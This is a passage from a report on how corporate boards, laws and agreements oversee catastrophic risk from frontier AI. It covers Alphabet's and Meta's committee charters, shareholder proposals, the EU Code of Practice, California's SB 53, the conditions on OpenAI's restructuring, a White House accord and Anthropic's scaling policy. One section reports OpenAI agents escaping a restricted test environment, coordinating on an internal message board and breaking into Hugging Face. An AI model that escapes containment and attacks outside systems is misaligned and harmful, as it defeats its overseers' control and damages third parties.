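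The later commitments also gave directors a less drastic option than firing the chief executive. Holding a model back for a month threatens nobody's job and need not frighten investors, so a board might be able to do it without the revolt that a dismissal would start. This is the best argument for the power to reverse a decision and for the Safety and Security Committee's authority to delay a release. But a month matters a good deal when competitors are close behind, and a committee that delayed several releases would face the pressures Tallarita described.

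Anthropic had already argued in print, before he wrote, that its trust works mainly through incentives. It expected directors who owe their seats to the trustees to weigh public safety in ordinary decisions, long before any confrontation. That may well be right, but the supermajority clause gives Anthropic's investors a lawful way to change the trust, while OpenAI's investors had no such power over the nonprofit board. Anthropic's investors would be most tempted to use the clause after the trust had acted against their interests.

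Toner and McCauley, who had been on the losing side in 2023, reached much the same conclusion as Tallarita. They wrote in *The Economist* that "without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", according to TIME. By the end of 2024, neither company had reported a case in which directors delayed a release against management's wishes and kept their seats, which would have been good evidence against that conclusion.

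## What Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta tell shareholders, 2023 to 2026

Item 407(h) required Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to describe their boards' role in risk oversight from 2023 to 2026, since all four were listed companies well before OpenAI and Anthropic made their first board commitments. All four, Alphabet through its subsidiary Google, also promised to publish safety frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments. They therefore describe the same technology to researchers and officials in one document and to shareholders in another. Alphabet and Meta allow the closest comparison of the two documents. Both companies reorganised their board committees in 2025, and in April 2026 each published a new safety framework and a new proxy statement about a week apart.

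### Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee

Alphabet's audit committee used to oversee most of the company's risks. Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) says regular reports from that committee and senior management kept the board "deeply involved" in overseeing AI. In October 2025 the board moved oversight of legal, policy, reputational and operational risks to a new Risk and Compliance Committee, while the audit committee kept oversight of financial matters and infrastructure reliability.

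Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the same three members and the same chair, Roger Ferguson, for both committees. Ferguson and Marty Chávez each work at an investment firm, and Robin Washington is operating and finance chief at Salesforce. Frances Arnold, a biochemist who would be an obvious person to read test results on biological weapons, sits on the governance committee instead, though Alphabet opens committee meetings to all directors. The board created the new committee in late October 2025, and it met once that year. That is roughly the pace its charter requires, which is at least four meetings a year.

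Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter mentions neither AI nor catastrophic risk. It lets the committee review the main risks and management's response to them, ask for any information it reasonably needs, and investigate with full access to records, facilities and employees. Managers responsible for risk may contact the committee directly at any time. The charter does not give the committee a vote on releasing a model. If the safety committee at Halden, the imaginary developer, had these powers, the head of safety could take the power-grid test results straight to the committee, which could order an inquiry. The chief executive could still release the model on June 15 unless the full board intervened.

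It is also unclear how far the committee is responsible for AI. The charter excludes any risk that the full board or another committee oversees directly. Alphabet told shareholders in 2026 that the full board oversees AI strategy and risk, and that the new committee helps with operational and other risks "including those related to AI, as needed". The company did not explain who decides when the committee's help is needed. Its chart of which body oversees which risk does not mention AI.

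Alphabet listed the areas of risk that AI may affect, including privacy, competition, regulation, children's safety online, human rights, staffing and reputation. It did not mention weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control over a model.

### Meta's two new committees

Meta's board once had a committee with fairly broad responsibility for AI. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) covered "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation". The company's 2025 proxy statement added "related risk exposures" to that description, as quoted in Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, a review for the proxy adviser Glass Lewis.

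In June 2025 the board disbanded that committee and split its risk work between two new ones. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) mentions "generative AI" once, in a list of product compliance subjects that also includes cybersecurity and young people's wellbeing. The new wording is probably narrower than the old, because "development" covers training a model, while product compliance seems to cover what Meta offers to users. A model that Meta trained and used only internally would fit the old description better, and California's SB 53 treats internal use as a possible source of catastrophic risk.

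Meta's other new committee, the Risk & Strategy Committee, has few duties concerning risk. The *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) lists reviewing strategic priorities and advising the board on balancing growth with the company's "risk exposures". It does not mention AI. Charles Songhurst, a technology investor, chairs the committee, and the other members are Marc Andreessen, John Arnold and Dana White. The committee met twice in 2025, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). A letter from the lead independent director in the proxy statement mentions "frontier models", but as part of the company's AI strategy, along with hiring and infrastructure.

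Meta's charters are much more precise about privacy. Meta runs its privacy programme under an order, published in 2020, from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. The same committee oversees privacy and generative AI, but its powers over the two are very different.

| Subject of the charter | Privacy programme | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's main power | Approves or rejects management's choice of the employees in charge and of an outside assessor | Oversees product compliance |
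| Who can remove those people | Only a majority of the committee | Not specified |
| Briefings | Every quarter, including on newly discovered risks | A general review of legal compliance at least once a year |
| Meetings without management | Every quarter, with the outside assessor | Not specified |
| Directors' qualifications | Must understand privacy policies and compliance programmes | Not specified |

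A company can therefore give a board committee decision rights over a technical subject without asking directors to manage it. An equivalent charter for catastrophic risk would let the committee approve the head of safety and an outside evaluator, prevent management from dismissing either, and hear from the evaluator in private every quarter. Meta probably gave its committee these powers over privacy largely because of the federal order, since the company adopted nothing similar for the other subjects on the list.

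### Who approves a release

Meta's safety documents are much more direct about catastrophe than its proxy statement. Meta committed in its earlier Frontier AI Framework to keeping the risk of "catastrophic outcomes" within tolerable levels. On April 8, 2026, it announced a more rigorous replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new framework also covers catastrophic outcomes and has a section on governance. Meta then used it to decide whether to release new models, as the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes for one of them.

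Meta filed its proxy statement eight days after that announcement. The section on the board's role in risk oversight assigns financial, legal, privacy and product risks to committees. It does not mention the framework or the catastrophic outcomes that Meta considers possible.

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, covers "severe risks" from powerful models. It is the fourth version since May 2024 and the first with a separate governance section, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

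Before publicly releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind must prepare a safety case, a documented argument that safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve it. That phrase could describe a board committee or a group of executives. In its annual account of responsible AI, Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The laboratory also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by two of its executives, and an AGI Safety Council under its co-founder Shane Legg, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

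Another body, the AGI Futures Council, consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. Google says it complements the launch reviews. It is not one of the five standing committees whose members and meetings Alphabet reports to shareholders. In its 2026 proxy statement, Alphabet responds to a proposal about misinformation by referring to "various internal committees" that include managers and directors.

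A council of this kind could give directors information that would never reach a quarterly committee meeting. It could also make them less independent, because they would help form plans that they later have to judge. OpenAI's first safety committee had this problem. Three of Alphabet's ten directors are not independent: the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. If they were the only directors on the council, it would add nothing to independent oversight.

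### The proposal to put AI in a charter

In 2026 the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, through the Shareholder Association for Research & Education, asked Alphabet's board to add AI to the audit committee's charter. The committee would formally oversee the responsible development and use of AI, including risks to human rights, and discuss significant matters with the full board.

The pension plan objected that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committee charters in October 2025 while spending more than $75 billion in a year to expand AI. The charters had included those rights since 2020. The plan also contrasted Alphabet with Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast, which had each assigned AI or its risks to at least one board committee.

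Alphabet's board recommended a vote against the proposal. It argued that the full board regularly discusses AI strategy, so every director is accountable, "not just a single committee". It also said that broad charters let committees stay "nimble and flexible" as risks change, and that the directors already have deep technical expertise.

The argument about accountability has some merit, because AI is central to Alphabet's business and directors can neglect a subject once a committee is responsible for it. But a board can discuss AI strategy without seeing any safety results, just as Blue Bell's directors heard about operations but not about listeria before the recalls. Flexibility also has a drawback, because outsiders cannot tell whether a committee with general responsibility for risk is neglecting a particular risk, as Boeing's neglected airplane safety.

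The proposal would not have resolved the question of catastrophic risk either, because it defined AI risks mainly in terms of human rights. An attack on a power grid would have counted only indirectly. The shareholders and the company disagreed about where to place oversight of AI, but neither mentioned the dangers that Google DeepMind's framework covers.

### Estimating support among outside shareholders

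The proposal won 3.73% of the vote at Alphabet's meeting on June 5, 2026. That figure understates support among ordinary investors because Alphabet's share classes have different voting rights. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry none, so ten Class B shares have more votes than ninety Class A shares.

If the founders and other insiders cast half of the votes at the meeting and all followed the board's recommendation, the 3.73% came entirely from outsiders, who cast the other half. Support among outsiders would then be 3.73% divided by 0.5, or about 7.5%. If insiders cast 60% of the votes, it would be 3.73% divided by 0.4, or about 9.3%. The table applies the same method to other proposals at the meeting.

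| Proposal to Alphabet, 2026 | Reported support | Outside support if insiders cast 50% | Outside support if insiders cast 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 18.5% | 23.2% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 12.21% | 24.4% | 30.5% |
| One vote for every share | 31.10% | 62.2% | 77.8% |

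On either assumption, most outside investors wanted equal voting rights and did not get them. More than nine in ten outside votes opposed the proposal on board oversight, so it would have failed even without the founders' votes. It also received less support than the two requests for reports. Investors may have accepted that the full board should oversee AI, or disliked telling a board how to write its charters. The proposal's choice of the audit committee may also have reduced support, since Alphabet had just moved many of its risks out of that committee.

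This result is hard to reconcile with investors' survey answers. In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 65% of US investors wanted all companies to disclose clearly how their boards oversee AI, and 49% wanted that oversight written into a charter or similar document, according to Wenger. But a survey counts each respondent once, while a vote counts shares, so a few very large fund managers can decide the outcome. Investors could also favour the principle in a survey without consequence, whereas voting for the proposal meant opposing the directors of a very profitable company.

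Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the company through a similar structure. Wenger notes that the overall results hid high support among outside investors for several shareholder proposals on Meta's 2025 ballot. In 2026 one proposal asked Meta to publish its voting results by share class, which would replace estimates like those above with actual figures. The board opposed it, saying the company already discloses its share structure and who owns the shares.

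Other proposals at Meta concerned data. One, which Boardroom Alpha attributes to the National Legal and Policy Center, asked for a report on how the company oversees the use of data in AI. Meta replied that its audit and privacy committee already oversees those practices and that another report would add nothing. PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment* records another proposal, on the board's oversight of data protection in Meta's chatbots. The asset manager Comgest said it would support that proposal.

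### Amazon keeps proposals off the ballot

In 2025, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, submitted a shareholder proposal to Amazon for an independent assessment of how well the board and its committees oversee AI's risks to human rights, according to ICCR's *Amazon 2025 Shareholder Proposals*. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2025 summary* reports that shareholders rejected it and the other seven shareholder proposals that year.

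Amazon's 2026 ballot had only four shareholder proposals, and the company opposed them all (Amazon 2026). Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* does not list board oversight of AI among their subjects. Minerva Analytics' *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* reports that the company had planned to exclude at least seven others, some of them about AI. One of these, from the American Baptist Home Mission Societies, asked the board to report "instances of misalignment" between Amazon's policies on responsible AI and its sales of AI and cloud services. It cited contracts with Israel's military and the US Department of Homeland Security (Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026)). PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* lists the proposal as omitted.

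Federal rules let a company leave out a shareholder proposal for certain reasons, for example because it concerns ordinary business. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter, a statement that the staff would not object. In November 2025 the SEC stepped back from answering these requests. Henderson and Smith (2026) explain in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* that companies then had to weigh the risk of a lawsuit or bad publicity without clear support from the regulator. Shareholders also lost a safeguard, because the staff no longer told companies when their reasons for exclusion were inadequate.

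About 300 proposals reached a vote at S&P 500 companies in 2026, 18% fewer than in 2025 and 43% fewer than in 2024. Those percentages imply a fall of about 30% between 2024 and 2025, so the decline began before the SEC changed its practice. The change may have contributed to the further decline in 2026.

In April 2026 SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups responded by urging Amazon shareholders to vote out four current or former members of the nominating and governance committee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026). The groups held that committee mainly responsible for the exclusions, citing its charter in PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, but shareholders backed the board. One of the four was Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher whose removal would have deprived the board of technical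 knowledge that few directors have.

Another group, United for Respect (2026), proposed oversight by people outside the board. Its draft resolution for the floor of the meeting called for an independent council on AI and automation, made up mainly of warehouse and other frontline workers, to review the systems Amazon uses to hire, schedule, discipline and dismiss staff. Although workers know a great deal about those systems, they know much less about whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

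### Proxy advisers and the SEC's advisory committee

Many institutional investors buy voting advice from proxy advisers, chiefly Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) reports that ISS reviewed proxy statements and concluded that formal board oversight of AI remained relatively limited. Glass Lewis thought Meta's disclosures about this oversight might be insufficient for a company that uses AI so widely.

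Investor pressure over AI is diffuse. In Glass Lewis's 2025 survey, 67% of US investors said they judge AI issues case by case, and 29% had no benchmarks or voting policies on them. Boards therefore have little reason to expect directors to lose their seats over weak disclosure. Directors of S&P 500 companies averaged 96% support in 2026, and the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees averaged 97%, according to Henderson and Smith. Nine shareholder proposals dealt explicitly with companies' use of AI in 2025, the same number as in 2024.

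A federal requirement would reach every listed company at once. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors' views to the agency, recommended that companies define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose how their boards oversee its deployment, and report its material effects on their operations and on consumers. The oversight disclosure would require Alphabet to explain which body oversees AI deployment, but Alphabet could answer "the full board" without disclosing what test results the directors see or whether they can stop a release. Because this disclosure concerns deployment, it also might not cover a dangerous model that a developer had trained but not yet used.

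The committee can only advise, and the SEC did not follow its earlier suggestion on cybersecurity disclosures. A rule requiring companies to describe how their boards oversee AI would also face the objections that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has raised to governance disclosure in general.

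## What frontier AI laws and agreements require of boards, 2025 to 2026

The SEC has left catastrophic AI risk to its general rules on risk oversight, but other authorities have dealt with frontier developers directly. Between summer 2025 and autumn 2026, the European Commission, California's legislature, two state attorneys general and the White House each produced terms that affect how boards oversee this risk. Some terms require a company to have oversight, by making a body of directors responsible for the risk or ensuring that it receives information. Others require the company to disclose its oversight publicly. A government can impose one requirement without the other, for example by requiring a committee but keeping everything about it confidential, or by requiring a published account of governance that need not mention the board.

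### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of a voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the Act. The Code's rules on systemic risk are in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the drafters wrote with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. Companies that don't sign the Code may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

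Companies that sign must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The Code describes one arrangement that creates a presumption of compliance:

- A specific board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or one or more "suitable independent bodies", oversees the company's risk processes.
- Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
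- Another executive, who does not run research or products, supports and monitors that work.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or the independent body whether the processes are adequate.

The Code therefore comes close to requiring a responsible board committee, but a company can avoid having one in two ways. It can divide the responsibilities differently and argue that its division suits its structure. It can also rely on an independent body that is not a committee of directors. The Code's glossary defines independence only for outside parties such as evaluators, so it is unclear which internal bodies would qualify as independent. Google could point to one of Google DeepMind's internal councils, but its argument would be weak if executives chair that council. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might have a better claim. Small and medium-sized companies can give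 the responsibility to a single director.

The overseers must receive some information, but it concerns whether the company's processes are adequate rather than the results for a particular model. At Halden, the imaginary developer, the head of internal audit could truthfully tell the safety committee each year that the testing process works, and the committee might still never see the test in which a model helped someone attack a power grid. Under the Code, Halden may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, but Halden chooses who makes that judgment.

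Regulators would learn much more than the public. A company's safety framework must describe how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk. Within five business days of approving the framework, the company must send the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also send the office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The report must describe how the company decided to go ahead, so a complete description would show whether directors took part. The office can also ask for the company's records of its key decisions on systemic risk.

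Signatories need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information. The public summary of a model report must cover the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but it need not explain who approved the release. A company could therefore leave its board out of the summary. By contrast, the EU's 2023 standards on climate and other sustainability matters required companies to publish who informs directors and how often.

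Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The experts who led the drafting doubted that the AI Office had enough people to use these powers well. They supported a proposal to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 staff and recommended a dedicated channel for AI company employees to report problems to the office.

### California's SB 53

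California requires developers to publish more than the EU does but is less prescriptive about board structure. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework that covers ten subjects. The ninth is "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest. None mentions a board or a committee, so a developer could comply by describing governance by a group of managers.

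Whatever the developer writes in its framework then becomes enforceable. If Halden's framework gave its safety committee a vote on every release, and the chief executive released a model without that vote, Halden would have broken its own framework, and California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. With each model release, Halden would also have to summarise the steps it had taken to follow the framework, including the committee's vote. If it later removed the vote, and the change was material, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The law allows a company to redact trade secrets and security details, but the company must describe what it has redacted and why.

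A company can avoid most of this exposure by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, and kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside it. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by a coalition that regards OpenAI's restructuring as a major loss for the public, calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. The older framework provides for outside parties to test models and safeguards, while under the newer one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older one also applies to models OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it releases. The coalition is not neutral, but one would expect these differences if a company faces fines for breaking the new document and probably not the old one.

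SB 53 mentions directors in its whistleblower rules. The rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. It must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

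Directors may receive nothing under this rule in a quarter when no one files a complaint. The channel can also be slow. A Halden engineer who sees the power-grid test on June 1 might file a complaint on June 3. If Halden reports to directors on the last day of each quarter, the complaint reaches them on June 30, fifteen days after the model's release.

Even if a report is late, its quarterly delivery would help shareholders with a Caremark claim prove that a director knew of the danger.

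The $1 million penalty covers the framework, public statements and incident reports. The duty to inform directors is in a different part of the law, which lets employees who win a lawsuit recover their legal fees. Nothing requires a company to publish the employees' reports or disclose how many its directors received. From 2027 the Attorney General must produce an annual summary, without names, of the employee reports reviewed by the Attorney General's office, but many internal complaints will never reach that office.

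New York has a frontier AI law of its own, the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The most detailed requirements for a board committee apply only to OpenAI. The company had planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had authority over its charitable assets. Delaware's Attorney General also represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

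OpenAI changed its plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, and kept the nonprofit in control. In late October 2025, both agreed not to object to the new version. Their conditions are in the Delaware announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI set up in 2024, remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. As long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, it alone appoints the new corporation's directors, and it can remove them. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up those shares, and it must notify California's Attorney General at least 21 days before consenting to certain changes, including a change of control of the corporation.

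Under the memorandum, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum attributes this power to the committee itself, whereas OpenAI's 2024 announcement left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release without the full board. The nonprofit and the corporation also had to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.

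An approval right is stronger than a right to block, but its value depends on which actions count as relating to "safety and security". If every major release counts, the committee votes on each one, but if management decides which releases raise a safety question, the committee votes only when management asks. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's Attorney General but did not have to publish it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the relevant wording and the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

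On safety and security matters, directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, they may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. If a month's delay would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales, they are supposed to ignore the loss to investors. The rule will be difficult to enforce because a director who cares about the money can usually give a reason connected to the mission, such as OpenAI's need for revenue to fund safety research.

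**Independence.** The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, must not sit on the corporation's board, but the SSC's other members may sit on both boards. The memorandum requires the corporation's audit, pay and nominating committees, but not the SSC, to consist solely of independent directors. OpenAI removed its employees from the SSC in 2024, but the memorandum does not expressly prevent the board from putting them back. OpenAI must notify California of material changes to the SSC's authority, but this requirement might not cover changes to its membership.

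Within a year of the restructuring, at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware Public Media (2025) described this as a requirement to add two independent members to the SSC, but the signed text does not require that director to join the committee.

Kolter may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, along with anything else they get on safety and security. This right depends on what management tells the directors, so an engineer's warning that never reaches them will not reach Kolter this way. Management also briefs the SSC before major releases.

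**Publication and enforcement.** The corporation must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but the memorandum does not require the report to cover the SSC. State officials have better access than the public, because senior managers must be available to meet California's Attorney General every quarter, and members of a separate nonprofit committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum sets no fines and ends only if both sides agree in writing. A San Francisco court would decide any dispute over it. Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she was prepared to sue if necessary.

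### What the committee has done with its powers

Kolter testified about the SSC's work in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had also asked many other times for more information or data before its final review, and that this had led to a delay as well.

Kolter's account of the delays is much better evidence of active oversight than anything OpenAI had disclosed by the end of 2024. The public still does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter also said nobody had pushed back, so the delays do not test Roberto Tallarita's argument that directors give way when investors and staff resist them. All of this became public through a former funder's lawsuit rather than an OpenAI report or filing.

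In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took part. The coalition's report describes several earlier warning signs. OpenAI researchers later said that agents had been communicating on an internal message board since May 12. On June 27 staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

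There is no public record of whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. The power to halt releases would have been of little use, because the models involved were still in testing. The SSC's authority also covers model development, so it could probably have ordered tighter controls on the tests if it had known about the problem. None of the published conditions required management to report the June warning to directors.

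The committee may also lack the capacity to look for such problems itself. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have any dedicated staff. Under the memorandum, the corporation must provide the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if they disagree. So if the SSC has no staff, the nonprofit's board is partly responsible.

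By September 2026 OpenAI had not named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. It had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both also joined the corporation's board. The deadline for naming the nonprofit-only director was late October, and the first annual report on the mission was due at about the same time.

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, did not mention the Safety and Security Committee's power to require safeguards or stop a release, which is the strongest power the company's directors hold. The framework had not changed since April 2025, but OpenAI said in August that it would update the document after the Hugging Face attack.

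### The White House accord

The federal government first acted in this area on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

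The accord calls for "robust internal processes and controls", as quoted in Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, and arranges them in four layers. First, a company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to gain unintended access to computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor or evaluator, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

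On paper this goes further than both SB 53, which requires no committee, and the EU Code, which accepts alternatives to one. The committee would also hear from people who do not work for management. But the four layers do not give the committee power to stop a release, or require anyone to publish the auditor's findings or the committee's response.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq notes that it imposes no penalties, names no auditors and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The companies did not agree on a common testing method, but they promised to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the Hindustan Times, the text leaves open the possibility of its measures becoming law.

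The accord could have some legal effect indirectly. If a large developer announced that an independent committee had reviewed its outside audit when none had, California could sue it for making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and investors in a listed company might be able to sue for fraud. A company that says only that it supports the accord runs little risk of either suit.

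Signing was a change of position for Google. In spring 2026, the board of its parent, Alphabet, opposed a shareholder proposal to make a named committee responsible for AI, arguing that the full board should be accountable. A few months later, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both companies, signed an agreement that calls for an independent board committee to oversee AI controls. Alphabet and Meta both have risk committees that could take on this oversight. OpenAI could presumably use the SSC, although it belongs to the nonprofit's board rather than the board of the company that builds the models.

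On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The signatories made their first dated promises about their boards at a meeting with administration officials on December 3, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports from a White House statement. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, the date by which the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

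The wording is weaker for the board than for the auditor, since a company that misses the January meeting can say it aimed to hold one. If a company hires its auditor at the end of December, the auditor will have at most a month before the committee meets, and the standards it would check may be only days old. So at the first meeting, directors will probably be able to confirm that the team, the auditor and the procedures exist, but not that they work.

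### Duties to have oversight and duties to disclose it

How much outsiders learn depends on which of these documents applies. Suppose Halden has signed the EU Code and the accord and is large enough for SB 53 to cover it. In June its safety committee asks for another month of work on the filters, and the chief executive agrees. Under the Code, the AI Office could learn of the request from the model report, which must describe how Halden decided to go ahead. Under SB 53, Californians could read about it in the system card if Halden's framework gives the committee a role in releases, but probably not otherwise. The accord would not require Halden to tell the public.

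The table compares the EU Code, SB 53, the conditions on OpenAI and the accord.

| Instrument | Oversight: must a board body be responsible? | Oversight: must information reach it? | Disclosure: must the company publish any of this? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary way to comply with the AI Act) | Not strictly; a board committee or another independent body creates a presumption of compliance | Yes, on whether risk processes are adequate; test results are not required | A summary, only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk; the AI Office gets the full documents | The European Commission, since August 2, 2026 |
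| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, whistleblower reports and the company's responses, at least quarterly | Yes, its governance practices, though these need not involve the board; not the whistleblower reports | The state Attorney General; employees can sue under the whistleblower rules |
| Attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI | Yes, the SSC | Yes, its chair gets the safety information that the corporation's board gets | An annual report on the mission, which need not cover the SSC | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, through the courts |
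| White House accord (voluntary) | Yes, an independent board committee | Yes, reports from the internal team and the outside auditor | No | Nobody |

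## What Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI disclosed on the way to the stock market, 2026

A company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers who controls it, even if no AI law applies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed on November 19. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June.

None of the three companies had to describe its board's oversight of risk in order to list. Form S-1 requires some of the disclosures in Item 407, including the independence of directors, but not the one on risk oversight, Item 407(h). That requirement first applies when a newly listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which for Anthropic and SpaceX will probably be in 2027. Investors in either offering had to rely on what the company chose to disclose about risk oversight. Most of what Anthropic disclosed was already in its safety policy before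 the offering.

### Who approves a risk report at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the fifth version that year, took effect on July 8, 2026. The first, in February, rewrote the policy and dropped a central promise to keep the risks of Anthropic's own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe.

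Anthropic can defend a decision to go ahead partly by pointing to the dangers that other companies' models already pose. It calls this "marginal risk analysis", and it is the only kind of argument that gives the board a vote on a risk report.

Normally, Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for weak points, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release or development that depends on it may proceed. Afterwards, they promptly send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report and the employees' criticisms.

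| Matter | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk report | Approve | Notified | Notified |
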